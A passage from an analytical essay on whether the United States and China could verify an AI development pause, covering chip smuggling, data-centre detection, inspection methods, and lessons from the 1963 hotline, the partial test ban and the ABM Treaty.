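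### When the threat to race again is empty

All these dates assume that the victim of a breakout would restart its own programme. In the game, restarting gives it 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6, so its threat to restart is credible. But if the risk in a joint race were above about 53 per cent instead of 40, with the other inputs unchanged, waiting would be better. The payoffs would then be ordered as in Chicken, and a cheater could expect its rival to give way. Even perfect monitoring would not deter the cheater, because the rival would still do better by waiting after it discovered the breakout.

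The scenario behind Gan's simulation is much more dangerous than the game, with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start. At that risk, the leader's threat to restart is not credible until safety research has made a race less deadly, which takes 6.1 months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, and the pause would have to hold for its first six months without any deterrent.

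Cooperation also breaks down when the danger is too low. In a milder version of the scenario, where a race from the start carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat to restart is credible from the first day. But avoiding a race is worth so much less that the governments will pay for very little monitoring. Cooperation ends almost immediately, or at month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

Yet extreme danger made restraint more secure in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a country racing alone faces the same risk as two racing together. In Gan's game, a country racing alone faces only a 20 per cent risk. If that risk were above 34 per cent, the payoff from racing alone (T) would fall below the payoff from mutual restraint (C), and a country that expected its rival to hold back would have no reason to race. A country's fear of its own AI can therefore replace the threat of punishment. Fear of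 a joint race strengthens that threat, but only until countries become too afraid to carry it out.

Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium in Gan's game, however cheap or thorough the monitoring is. If Beijing expects Washington to advance in secret, pausing gives it a payoff of 1.0 if it finds out in time and restarts, and 0.6 if it doesn't, while advancing guarantees 1.0. The two governments could therefore sign the agreement, pay for the inspectors and still both break it on the first day. Mutual racing is an equilibrium in the repeated game too, because neither country gains by holding back if it expects the other to race in every round.

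## What each side can see of the other's AI development

In the models of a repeated race, an agreement on restraint needed a 32, 50 or 95 per cent chance that a breakout would be detected in time. The real chance would depend partly on the form the breakout took. Satellite images show a large data centre's cooling equipment, but a better training method may exist only in a few researchers' files.

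### Chips and smuggling

Advanced AI runs on specialised chips that very few companies can make. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that monitors could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. It does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

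Chips already in use are harder to account for. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, but has matched only 15 per cent of them to specific buildings. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

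The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so smuggling tests how well a government can track chips that someone wants to hide. Researchers measure mixed stocks of chips in *H100 equivalents*, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

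Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. Indictments and news reports about chips leaving legal supply chains suggested about 530,000, and evidence about sellers in China suggested about 700,000. The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling is ever discovered. Epoch AI assumes between 10 and 80 per cent, with a middle value of 25 per cent, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The middle value is lower than even the 32 per cent in Gan's model of a pause, and it includes cases discovered long after the chips had gone.

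Mismatches in official trade records can suggest that chips have moved, but they don't show where the chips are now. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Even Nvidia can lose track of the chips it makes. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, after inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

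Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia could catalogue only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and the Justice Department is still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Similarly, if a treaty inspector found 50,000 chips missing, the gap would be alarming but would not prove a breakout.

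The smuggled stock would be enough for six clusters of 100,000 H100 equivalents, so a limit based only on legal sales would miss a lot of computing power. But the smuggling record may be a poor guide to cheating on a treaty. Selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, so the Chinese authorities have had little reason to stop it. If an agreement let Chinese companies own these chips as long as they declared them, many owners would no longer need to hide them.

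Epoch AI's figure also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, a practice American rules generally allow. A limit on the chips inside each country would miss these too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses computing power without something like a requirement that providers identify their customers.

### Buildings, heat and electricity

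*National technical means* are satellites and other sensors that a state can use without entering its rival's territory. They work well on large data centres but badly on small ones, mainly because of how the buildings get rid of heat. The table is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis.

| Computing power (H100 equivalents) | Approximate power use | What an outside observer might notice |
|---|---|---|
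| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large cooling plant, which is difficult but not impossible to hide |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers on a surprisingly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container |

The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres, which in a test found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that the 10-megawatt figure is based on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a government that tried to conceal its data centres might hide clusters with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

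Electricity use is another clue, because data centres draw a steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings do not. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern, and American officials have counted 137 such mines in the United States. A foreign government would also have to get the records from its rival's utilities, through cooperation or espionage.

A treaty based on counting chips must set a cluster size above which monitoring begins. One of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare sets it at 16 H100s. Satellites are reliable only for sites more than 600 times that size, so checking compliance would depend almost entirely on honest declarations, sales records and informants. A rule for clusters above 100,000 chips would be much easier to check, but it would allow much dangerous work if smaller clusters could do it.

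### Advances that need no new building

A satellite can show that a data centre is operating but not what it is computing. A developer can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one week and train a more capable model the next. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much computing power five leading developers devote to research, training and inference (running finished models). Such estimates might reveal a lasting shift towards training, but probably not a single secret training run. A cap on the number of chips therefore also requires some check on how they are used.

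Progress in algorithms is even harder to observe, and it steadily weakens any limit on chips. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the computing power needed for a dangerous model to a third each year. A project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 after about two years and 1,000 after about four. By then it would fit into a building that looks no different from a hotel in satellite images. If the requirement fell tenfold each year, the drop to 1,000 would take only two years. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would extend it to more sites that are harder to find.

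A country could cheat without hiding all of its work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how it could invent a forbidden method on a small secret cluster, then use that method in a large training run on monitored chips. The monitored chips would all be where the treaty required, so inspectors could catch this only by reading the training code and looking for methods they had not seen before.

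Laboratories also use new AI systems internally before releasing them, and those systems may speed up the development of their successors. Outsiders usually estimate the gap between American and Chinese AI by comparing released models on the same tests, but this method cannot detect a secret lead. Public evidence could not rule out a gap smaller than the six months in Gan's model. Counting chips would not reveal an unreleased system if it ran on declared chips. The people who work with the system are the most likely to expose it.

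Stealing a model leaves even fewer signs. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them obtains the model without paying for the training run. The victim still has the original and may never notice. The thief needs chips only to run or adapt the model, so inspectors enforcing a treaty by looking for large training runs would find none. Another method is *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The US House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) describes an investigation that covered both smuggling and distillation.

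In Gan's scenario, a follower gets most of its progress from the leader's knowledge. If that is right, the leader may gain as much time to respond to a breakout by guarding its own laboratories as by watching its rival's data centres.

### How inspectors would check an agreement

Under the pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, training takes place only in audited clusters, and each side opens its research to the other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared ones.

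Each country would declare what chips it has, where they are and what they do. Inspectors could compare this list with factory output and sales records to find chips left off the list. They would have to repeat the comparison often, since the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) outlines a counting procedure meant for American export controls. The company uploads its documents. Inspectors then visit, with or without notice, and take photographs that record the time and place. They compare serial numbers with the company's inventory and report any discrepancies.

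Inspectors cannot rely on serial numbers alone, however. American prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server manufacturer Super Micro helped smuggle chips to China and set up non-working replicas for inspectors to find. According to *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, the alleged smugglers used a hair dryer to remove labels from real servers, then put the labels on fake ones. Treaty inspectors would presumably have to run calculations on at least a sample of the machines.

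Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips have been used for. A developer could keep records of each training run, including its code, data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts on a computer that both sides trusted and check whether the results matched the records. They could also use power meters to estimate how much computing a data centre had done and compare this with the declared total. The comparison should reveal an omission as large as half the work.

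Hardware could make some of these checks automatic. Security features inside a chip could log its activity, or a device between chips could intercept the data they exchange. Baker and colleagues count six layers of verification: the chip features, the intercepting devices, power sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

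Few of these layers are ready for use against a determined state:

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Inspectors could start now | Continuous coverage, and reliable ways to detect elaborate deception |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Simple programmes with precedents | Evidence that they would work against a loyal or frightened staff |
| National intelligence | Agencies already do this | Findings that third parties can easily check |
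| Power sensors and reruns of training | Designs and early methods | Tests for faked code and data, suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | Designs that could fit existing chips | Working devices, and software to interpret the data |
| Security features inside chips | Some versions are common | Designs that both sides trust, adopted in leading chips |

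*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as usable now, but not the most demanding form of audit, which would combine short-notice visits, continuous monitoring and destructive testing of sample chips. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain easy to evade until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that testing and installing such mechanisms will take "substantial time" and recommends starting early on the parts that can't be sped up. If an accident frightened both governments into an agreement next month, they would have to begin with inspectors, informants and spies.

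Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, the parties can agree to switch it off and keep checking that it stays off. A halt is cruder than a limit and requires governments to give up more, but it is easier to verify at known sites. It does not address sites that inspectors have not found.

### When inspection exposes the inspected state

Better inspection is not always more acceptable to the state being inspected. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) observes that rivals who both pay for an arms race could usually do better by agreeing not to have one. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they seldom agree, because a state can show that it is complying by letting the other side inspect. But inspectors also see things that would help their own side in a war.

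In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm secretly and another wants to make sure that it doesn't. Their transparency requirement is that monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating. Their security requirement is that it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If any monitoring good enough to deter cheating would also reveal too much, no agreement is possible.

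An example with invented numbers shows how much transparency an agreement can require. Suppose the two states together gain 2 points by keeping the agreement instead of letting it collapse, and arming successfully would leave the cheater 10 points better off than a collapse would. The cheater loses 0.2 points on each attempt, and a point in the next period is worth 0.95 points now. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the monitoring state must detect at least 33 per cent of failed attempts, and if the chance is 20 per cent, it must detect at least 87 per cent. A technology that moves quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

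Fear can lower the detection rate that an agreement requires. If both states come to see an arms race as 1 point worse for each of them, whether or not the cheater has succeeded in arming, an agreement becomes worth 4 points more than its collapse instead of 2. The required detection rate then falls from 87 to 31 per cent. The security requirement also becomes easier to meet, because exploiting the inspections to win an arms race is less attractive.

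Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of monitoring would always make an agreement possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The monitoring costs in Gan's model include only the resources spent, so any danger from what inspectors might learn would make an agreement even harder to reach.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow him. The remaining doubt about Iraq's weapons contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they might reveal its weaknesses, but the great powers still limited their largest warships, which spies could count without inspections.

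AI inspections would carry similar risks. A complete list of data centres could be used to choose targets, a greater danger if governments adopt the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Inspectors with access to training code could learn valuable methods, and a careless or dishonest inspector might help someone steal the model weights. A country with a clear lead would have more to lose from such leaks and theft. Coe and Vaynman add that inspections are riskier for a secretive state because they may reveal more that its rivals do not already know. By that reasoning, Washington might worry mainly about its companies' models, and Beijing about nearly everything else around the data centre.

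Baker and colleagues hope that technology can reduce the conflict between the two requirements. A device that both sides had examined could check a training run in private and report only whether the run followed the rules. Each government would still have to trust that the device had no hidden flaw that would let the other steal models or fake compliance. Beijing might be especially hard to convince, because many of the chips come from American designers.

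### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

How much inspection conflicts with secrecy depends largely on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines 24 technologies with both military and civilian uses for how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart and how widely the technology has spread through armed forces and the economy. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses look alike, and looking closely exposes many other secrets when the technology is widespread.

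Civilian and military nuclear programs are hard to tell apart because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. But the plant is isolated from most other military activity, so governments have tolerated intrusive inspections, which reveal few other military secrets. Inspecting a warship could reveal many naval secrets, but other countries can distinguish it from a cargo ship without going aboard.

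Technologies with both problems fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where agreements have nearly always failed. Satellites entered it in the 1970s, as they became more versatile and more widely used. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the United States thought that inspections close enough to tell the difference would reveal too much. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement. The one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

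Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up there too, because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and the technology is likely to become part of almost everything armies and companies do.

Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence. They argue that a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which satellites could find without inspections. Since superintelligence doesn't exist yet, no army or industry depends on it. States could protect their other secrets by keeping the biggest training clusters away from the computers that run military AI. They also think the danger is so great that governments would accept some exposure.

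Their argument is strongest if superintelligence comes from a separate, enormous government-run project, and weaker if it grows out of ordinary commercial models. Companies already build very large data centres to train general-purpose systems, and the same system may write software for a bank and find weaknesses in an enemy's network. China's State Security Minister had the second use in mind when he warned about Anthropic's Mythos. An observer could see that a company was training a bigger model but not whether that model would be dangerous, which the company itself might not know.

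An agreement would also have to stop a project well before it succeeded, so the line between permitted and banned models would fall among those already widely used or their close relatives. Superintelligence would be distinctive once it existed, but that is little help at this earlier stage. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make a project harder to recognise.

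Governments can sometimes make different uses of a technology easier to tell apart. In 1964, the United States wanted inspections to verify a proposed freeze on missiles, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights, but Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, Soviet missiles stood in underground silos while space rockets still used open launch pads, and Washington stopped asking for inspections. Requiring the largest AI training runs to take place at separate, declared sites might make them similarly easy to distinguish from other AI work. But the Soviet Union had its own reasons for putting missiles in silos, whereas AI companies would lose money if they could not switch chips between training and serving customers.

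For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with them instead of what they possess. Harmful actions are easier to observe than hidden capabilities, though a government can respond only after the damage has occurred. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack on a power grid, but such rules offer little protection against loss of control, because people might not be able to respond afterwards.

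## What fear produced after the Cuban Missile Crisis: the hotline and the partial test ban

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. Within ten months they had agreed on a direct line between their leaders, known as the hotline, and on a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. During those months they also tried and failed to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. The same two leaders dealt with all three proposals after the same scare, so a difference in fear can't easily explain why two succeeded and one failed.

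### An idea older than the crisis

According to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017), the strategist Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of Parade magazine, suggested a hotline between the American and Soviet leaders in 1958. In 1960, Gorkin put the idea to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, and John F. Kennedy, then a presidential candidate, and both expressed interest.

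American officials took up the proposal in 1961, when they expected a crisis over Berlin. A June memorandum, printed in the State Department's *Volume V Soviet Union*, warned that if either country came to think a strike by the other was probable, "it may well hit first". In Jervis's stag hunt, a hunter who expects another to leave has a similar reason to leave first. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, had suggested that Kennedy raise the proposal with Khrushchev at their Vienna summit earlier that month, but Kennedy did not, apparently because other matters took up the time.

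The CIA's draft assessment *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961) doubted that the leaders could achieve much by talking. Khrushchev's word that he was not attacking would reassure nobody, since an attacker would say the same. Aumann later made the same objection to cheap talk in general. But the CIA thought that some messages would be believed. If a missile escaped control, its owner could warn the target, and the target would probably accept the explanation, because nobody planning a surprise attack would begin with one missile and a warning. A president who suspected an attack could also announce that he was putting his bombers on alert, which was much safer than striking first.

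In 1962, the United States in April and the Soviet Union in July included better communications between leaders in their plans for general disarmament. Moscow would not separate the idea from the rest of its programme, and Kennedy did not seem to be in a hurry. When a reporter asked him that July about a telephone line to Khrushchev, Kennedy answered that "the problem is not at the present time communications" (*The President's News Conference*, 1962). He said that the two sides understood each other but disagreed.

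### Eleven hours for a letter

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, private messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take hours to arrive. On 26 October 1962, a messenger took a private letter from Khrushchev to the American embassy in Moscow, which translated it and telegraphed it to Washington. The telegram, reprinted as *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), records that the letter reached the embassy at 4:43 p.m. Moscow time and the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, about eleven and a half hours later. On 28 October, Khrushchev broadcast a message to Kennedy, who replied before receiving the official text, as he explained in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962). Broadcasting was quicker, but it meant negotiating in public.

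Khrushchev's letter to Kennedy of 26 October came close to making their fear of war common knowledge. Khrushchev wrote that each country would answer an attack in kind, and added, "I think that you also understand this." He compared the crisis to a knotted rope and warned that if both men kept pulling, the knot would become too tight for either to untie. But a leader who sincerely feared war could still be an unreliable source on his own actions. In the same letter, Khrushchev assured Kennedy that the weapons in Cuba were purely defensive, which Kennedy did not believe.

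On 12 December, the United States proposed a hotline again at the disarmament talks in Geneva, this time as one of several measures that the two sides could adopt separately. According to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), the Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, the two countries signed the agreement on 20 June, and the line began working on 30 August.

### What the two governments installed

The United States and the Soviet Union chose teleprinters rather than telephones for the hotline. When the Soviet Union accepted the proposal, Time magazine reported that Kennedy feared a few heated words might lead to war. Teleprinters gave each side time to think and to translate properly.

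The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) between the United States and the Soviet Union provided for a telegraph cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Moscow would send messages in Russian and Washington in English, and each government gave the other four sets of teleprinters for its own language. The United States also sold the Soviet Union encoding machines, and each side made the key tapes for its own outgoing messages. They divided the cost of leasing the cable roughly by geography.

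The memorandum required each government to keep its end of the line working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it did not require the leader to reply.

### How much of this was due to fear

The timing suggests that fear mattered. The idea had made little progress in four years, but after the crisis the two governments agreed to it in about six months. Miller writes that the proposal suddenly became appealing and feasible once the leaders had faced the prospect of nuclear war.

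But American officials were already afraid in June 1961, when they wrote about one side hitting first, and their fear did not get the hotline onto the agenda at Vienna. The missile crisis frightened the two leaders, but it also showed them a specific problem they could fix, which was that messages arrived late. Kennedy had denied in July that communications were the problem, and he might have kept that view after an equally frightening crisis in which every message arrived on time. Fear was therefore probably a contributing cause, but the historical record does not show whether it mattered more than the practical lesson.

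The hotline was also very easy to agree on. It limited no weapons, so neither side had anything to verify. A government that secretly neglected its end would have gained nothing, and one that maintained its end while the other didn't would have lost little more than the rent on a cable. In the terms of the earlier models, T was no better than C and S was hardly worse than R, so neither government needed to trust the other much.

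The CIA expected the hotline to make China more suspicious of Moscow and to annoy Charles de Gaulle and the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, who might see it as a way for the superpowers to settle matters without consulting their allies. The agency also thought Khrushchev would like the idea for the prestige it would bring him and his country, a motive unrelated to fear.

### The line in use

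President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, first used the hotline in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Egypt and Syria were Soviet allies, and Moscow suspected Washington of helping Israel. Simon and Simon found that the two leaders did not use the line from 12 May to 4 June, while the situation steadily worsened. Once the fighting began, they exchanged 19 messages in six days.

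The hotline worked best on 8 June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack so that Moscow would not misread the movements of American forces nearby. Kosygin had not heard about it, and passed the news on to Egypt.

Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to send an ultimatum. If Israel did not stop fighting, he wrote, the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military". According to Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, Johnson responded by ordering the American Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The two leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours. Johnson's contained no threats, and the fighting ended that day.

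Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at this point. But without the hotline, Kosygin could have sent his threat another way, and Johnson's assurances that Israel was about to stop would have taken longer to reach him. Simon and Simon credit the peaceful outcome mostly to the restraint of American officials.

They also found that the rest of the Soviet government could not keep up with the hotline. Moscow seems to have settled the wording of one message during the night of 5 June but did not send it for about ten hours. Johnson's reply arrived after the two countries' ambassadors in New York had begun their next meeting. A Soviet deputy foreign minister then had to call New York on an open line to say that new instructions were coming.

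In September 1971, the two governments agreed to add satellite links to the hotline, which came into use in 1978. The *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* and the Soviet Union kept the original circuits in service until the satellites worked and both sides agreed to retire them. A separate agreement on nuclear accidents, signed at the same time, named some occasions for using the hotline, such as missile launches that the other side might misunderstand. In 1962, the United States had thought it unnecessary to list such occasions in advance.

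### When nobody answers

The United States and China have had similar hotlines for decades. Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed in 1997 to set up a link between the two presidents, and the defence ministries agreed on their own telephone link in 2008.

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island with its crew of 24. American officials later complained that for hours they could not get anyone in Beijing to take their calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon said Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart and Beijing had declined. China's defence ministry replied that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a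 conversation.

The equipment was not at fault in either case. Officials may have stayed silent because, in a centralised system, they will not speak to a foreign government until their leaders have decided what to say. The Soviet delays of 1967 had a similar cause. Silence can also be deliberate. The CIA pointed out in 1961 that governments in a crisis often keep their intentions unclear to discourage the other side from taking further risks, and that a direct line might lead one side to demand explanations that the other did not want to give.

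Neither incident brought the two countries near to war, so both show how such lines work when fear is mild. In October 1962 and June 1967, when the danger was much greater, both leaders did reply. An AI accident could look more like the collision near Hainan, at least in the first hours, when one government would be embarrassed and neither would be sure how serious it was. That would be a difficult test for the AI incident channel agreed in 2026.

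### The test ban that needed no inspectors

Negotiations to end nuclear testing began in 1958, four years before the missile crisis. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer to work out what instruments could detect. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts would pick up explosions in the atmosphere as small as one kiloton (a thousand tonnes of TNT), and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But an underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the American government insisted on sending inspectors to examine some of the doubtful cases.

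The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped nuclear testing for almost three years while they negotiated, without any treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, when Khrushchev was under pressure from his armed forces, even though fear of war was rising during the Berlin crisis.

After the missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wrote of making a new effort on arms control. Khrushchev had refused all inspections since late 1961, but in December 1962 he told Kennedy that he would accept two or three a year. The United States had once wanted 20 a year and now wanted eight to ten. According to Burr and Montford, Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspections would work.

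A misunderstanding made matters worse. After two informal conversations with the American negotiator Arthur Dean, Soviet officials believed he had proposed two to four inspections, so Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten, with only two in regions without earthquakes. No interpreter had been present, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

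The original American quota was meant to cover a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. The table is based on the assumptions that some of these were secret tests and that inspectors randomly chose which ones to examine.

| Inspections a year | Whose figure | Chance of examining a single secret test | Chance of examining at least one of ten |
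|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Soviet | 3% | 27% |
| 5 | The fewest Kennedy would consider | 5% | 42% |
| 10 | Top of the American offer | 10% | 67% |
| 20 | Earlier American | 20% | 90% |

Real inspectors would have done better, because they would have gone to the most suspicious sites first. Even so, neither three inspections nor five could have made a single hidden test very risky, though either number might have worried a government planning a whole series. The two sides were so close that the number alone seems a poor reason to abandon the treaty.

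Khrushchev had a stronger objection to letting in any inspectors. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. He had some reason to be suspicious of inspections, since President Dwight Eisenhower had seen them partly as a way to open up Soviet society. In September 1962, scientists from both countries suggested unmanned seismic stations. Kennedy's advisers told him that the two or three stations Khrushchev had in mind were far too few, and that such stations could not replace inspectors anyway.

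In July 1963, negotiators met in Moscow to try again, and Khrushchev said at the start that he would no longer accept inspections. The negotiators turned at once to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Kennedy spoke during the talks, at another *President's News Conference* (1963), of ending tests at least where "on-the-ground inspection is not required for reasonable security". The delegations finished the text in ten days, and their governments signed it on 5 August. The treaty also let a country withdraw if another country's test threatened its security, which limited what it could lose by trusting its rivals.

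### Fallout, China and West Germany

Like the hotline, the partial test ban was first proposed before the crisis. The United States had suggested one in 1959 and 1961, and the text agreed in Moscow was largely an American and British draft from August 1962. Khrushchev rejected such a ban until late spring 1963, more than six months after the missiles had left Cuba, so if fear changed his mind, it did so slowly.

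Burr and Montford agree that the crisis made both sides more interested in a treaty, but they give at least as much weight to other motives. Radioactive fallout from atmospheric tests had alarmed people around the world since the 1950s. It harmed them no matter whose bomb had produced it, and a partial ban dealt with it almost as well as a full one. Kennedy also wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and above all to keep them from China. In March 1963, he said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Soviet leaders worried more about West Germany. Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation in Moscow, believed that Khrushchev also wanted the treaty in order to isolate China, with which he was quarrelling.

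Trust between the two leaders also grew gradually after the missile crisis ended peacefully, according to the summary of *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban* by Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission. In June 1963, Kennedy called for better relations in a speech that Khrushchev praised as the best by any president since Roosevelt. Kennedy also pledged to stop atmospheric testing as long as others did, the Arms Control Association notes. By Kydd's reasoning, the pledge was a useful signal because a government bent on winning the arms race would have been reluctant to make it. If Seaborg is right, fear helped produce the treaty partly by giving the two men a reason to build trust, rather than by making trust unnecessary.

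### How far up the ranking fear reached

On the scale of cooperation from talks to a joint halt, the hotline counts as an incident channel. The partial test ban ranks slightly higher, between rules that require neither side to give up an advantage and verified limits. It ended a kind of testing that both armed forces had wanted to continue, but each side could check compliance with its own instruments and keep improving its warheads underground. A comprehensive ban would have fully qualified as a verified limit, but Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on one even after the missile crisis.

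The two bans also differed in how much opposition they faced from the American military. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that the United States needed to test in every environment to stay ahead in nuclear weapons, and their opposition could have defeated a comprehensive treaty in the Senate even if Khrushchev had admitted the inspectors. They accepted the partial ban on conditions that included continued underground testing, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19. In August 1963, the month of the signing, the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing a series of more powerful underground tests.

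## Why the 1972 ABM Treaty was concluded: the competing explanations

The partial test ban did not stop the two countries from building missiles, and almost nine years passed before they agreed on any limits. On 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It restricted defences against nuclear missiles so tightly that both populations remained open to attack.

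Historians and political scientists have at least six explanations for the ABM Treaty other than mutual fear, and declassified records give most of them some support. Mutual fear seems a more obvious explanation for this treaty than for most agreements, because each government gave up a weapon that might have saved some of its own people.

### Why a shield can look like a threat

An ABM system destroys missiles or their warheads in flight. The systems of the time used large radars to track an attack and nuclear-armed interceptor missiles to stop it.

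Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one of them also has 100 interceptors that never miss. If its rival fires all its missiles, 900 get through. But if the defended country attacks first and destroys 900 of its rival's missiles on the ground, its interceptors can stop the remaining 100. The interceptors are therefore far more useful to a country that strikes first than to one that waits.

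The rival therefore has reason to build more missiles, and in a crisis it may want to fire them before it loses them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) attributes America's choice not to defend itself against large nuclear powers to these two worries. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told Congress in June 1972 that limiting defences "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems", according to *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, a collection of declassified American documents (Burr, 2001).

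### What the treaty allowed

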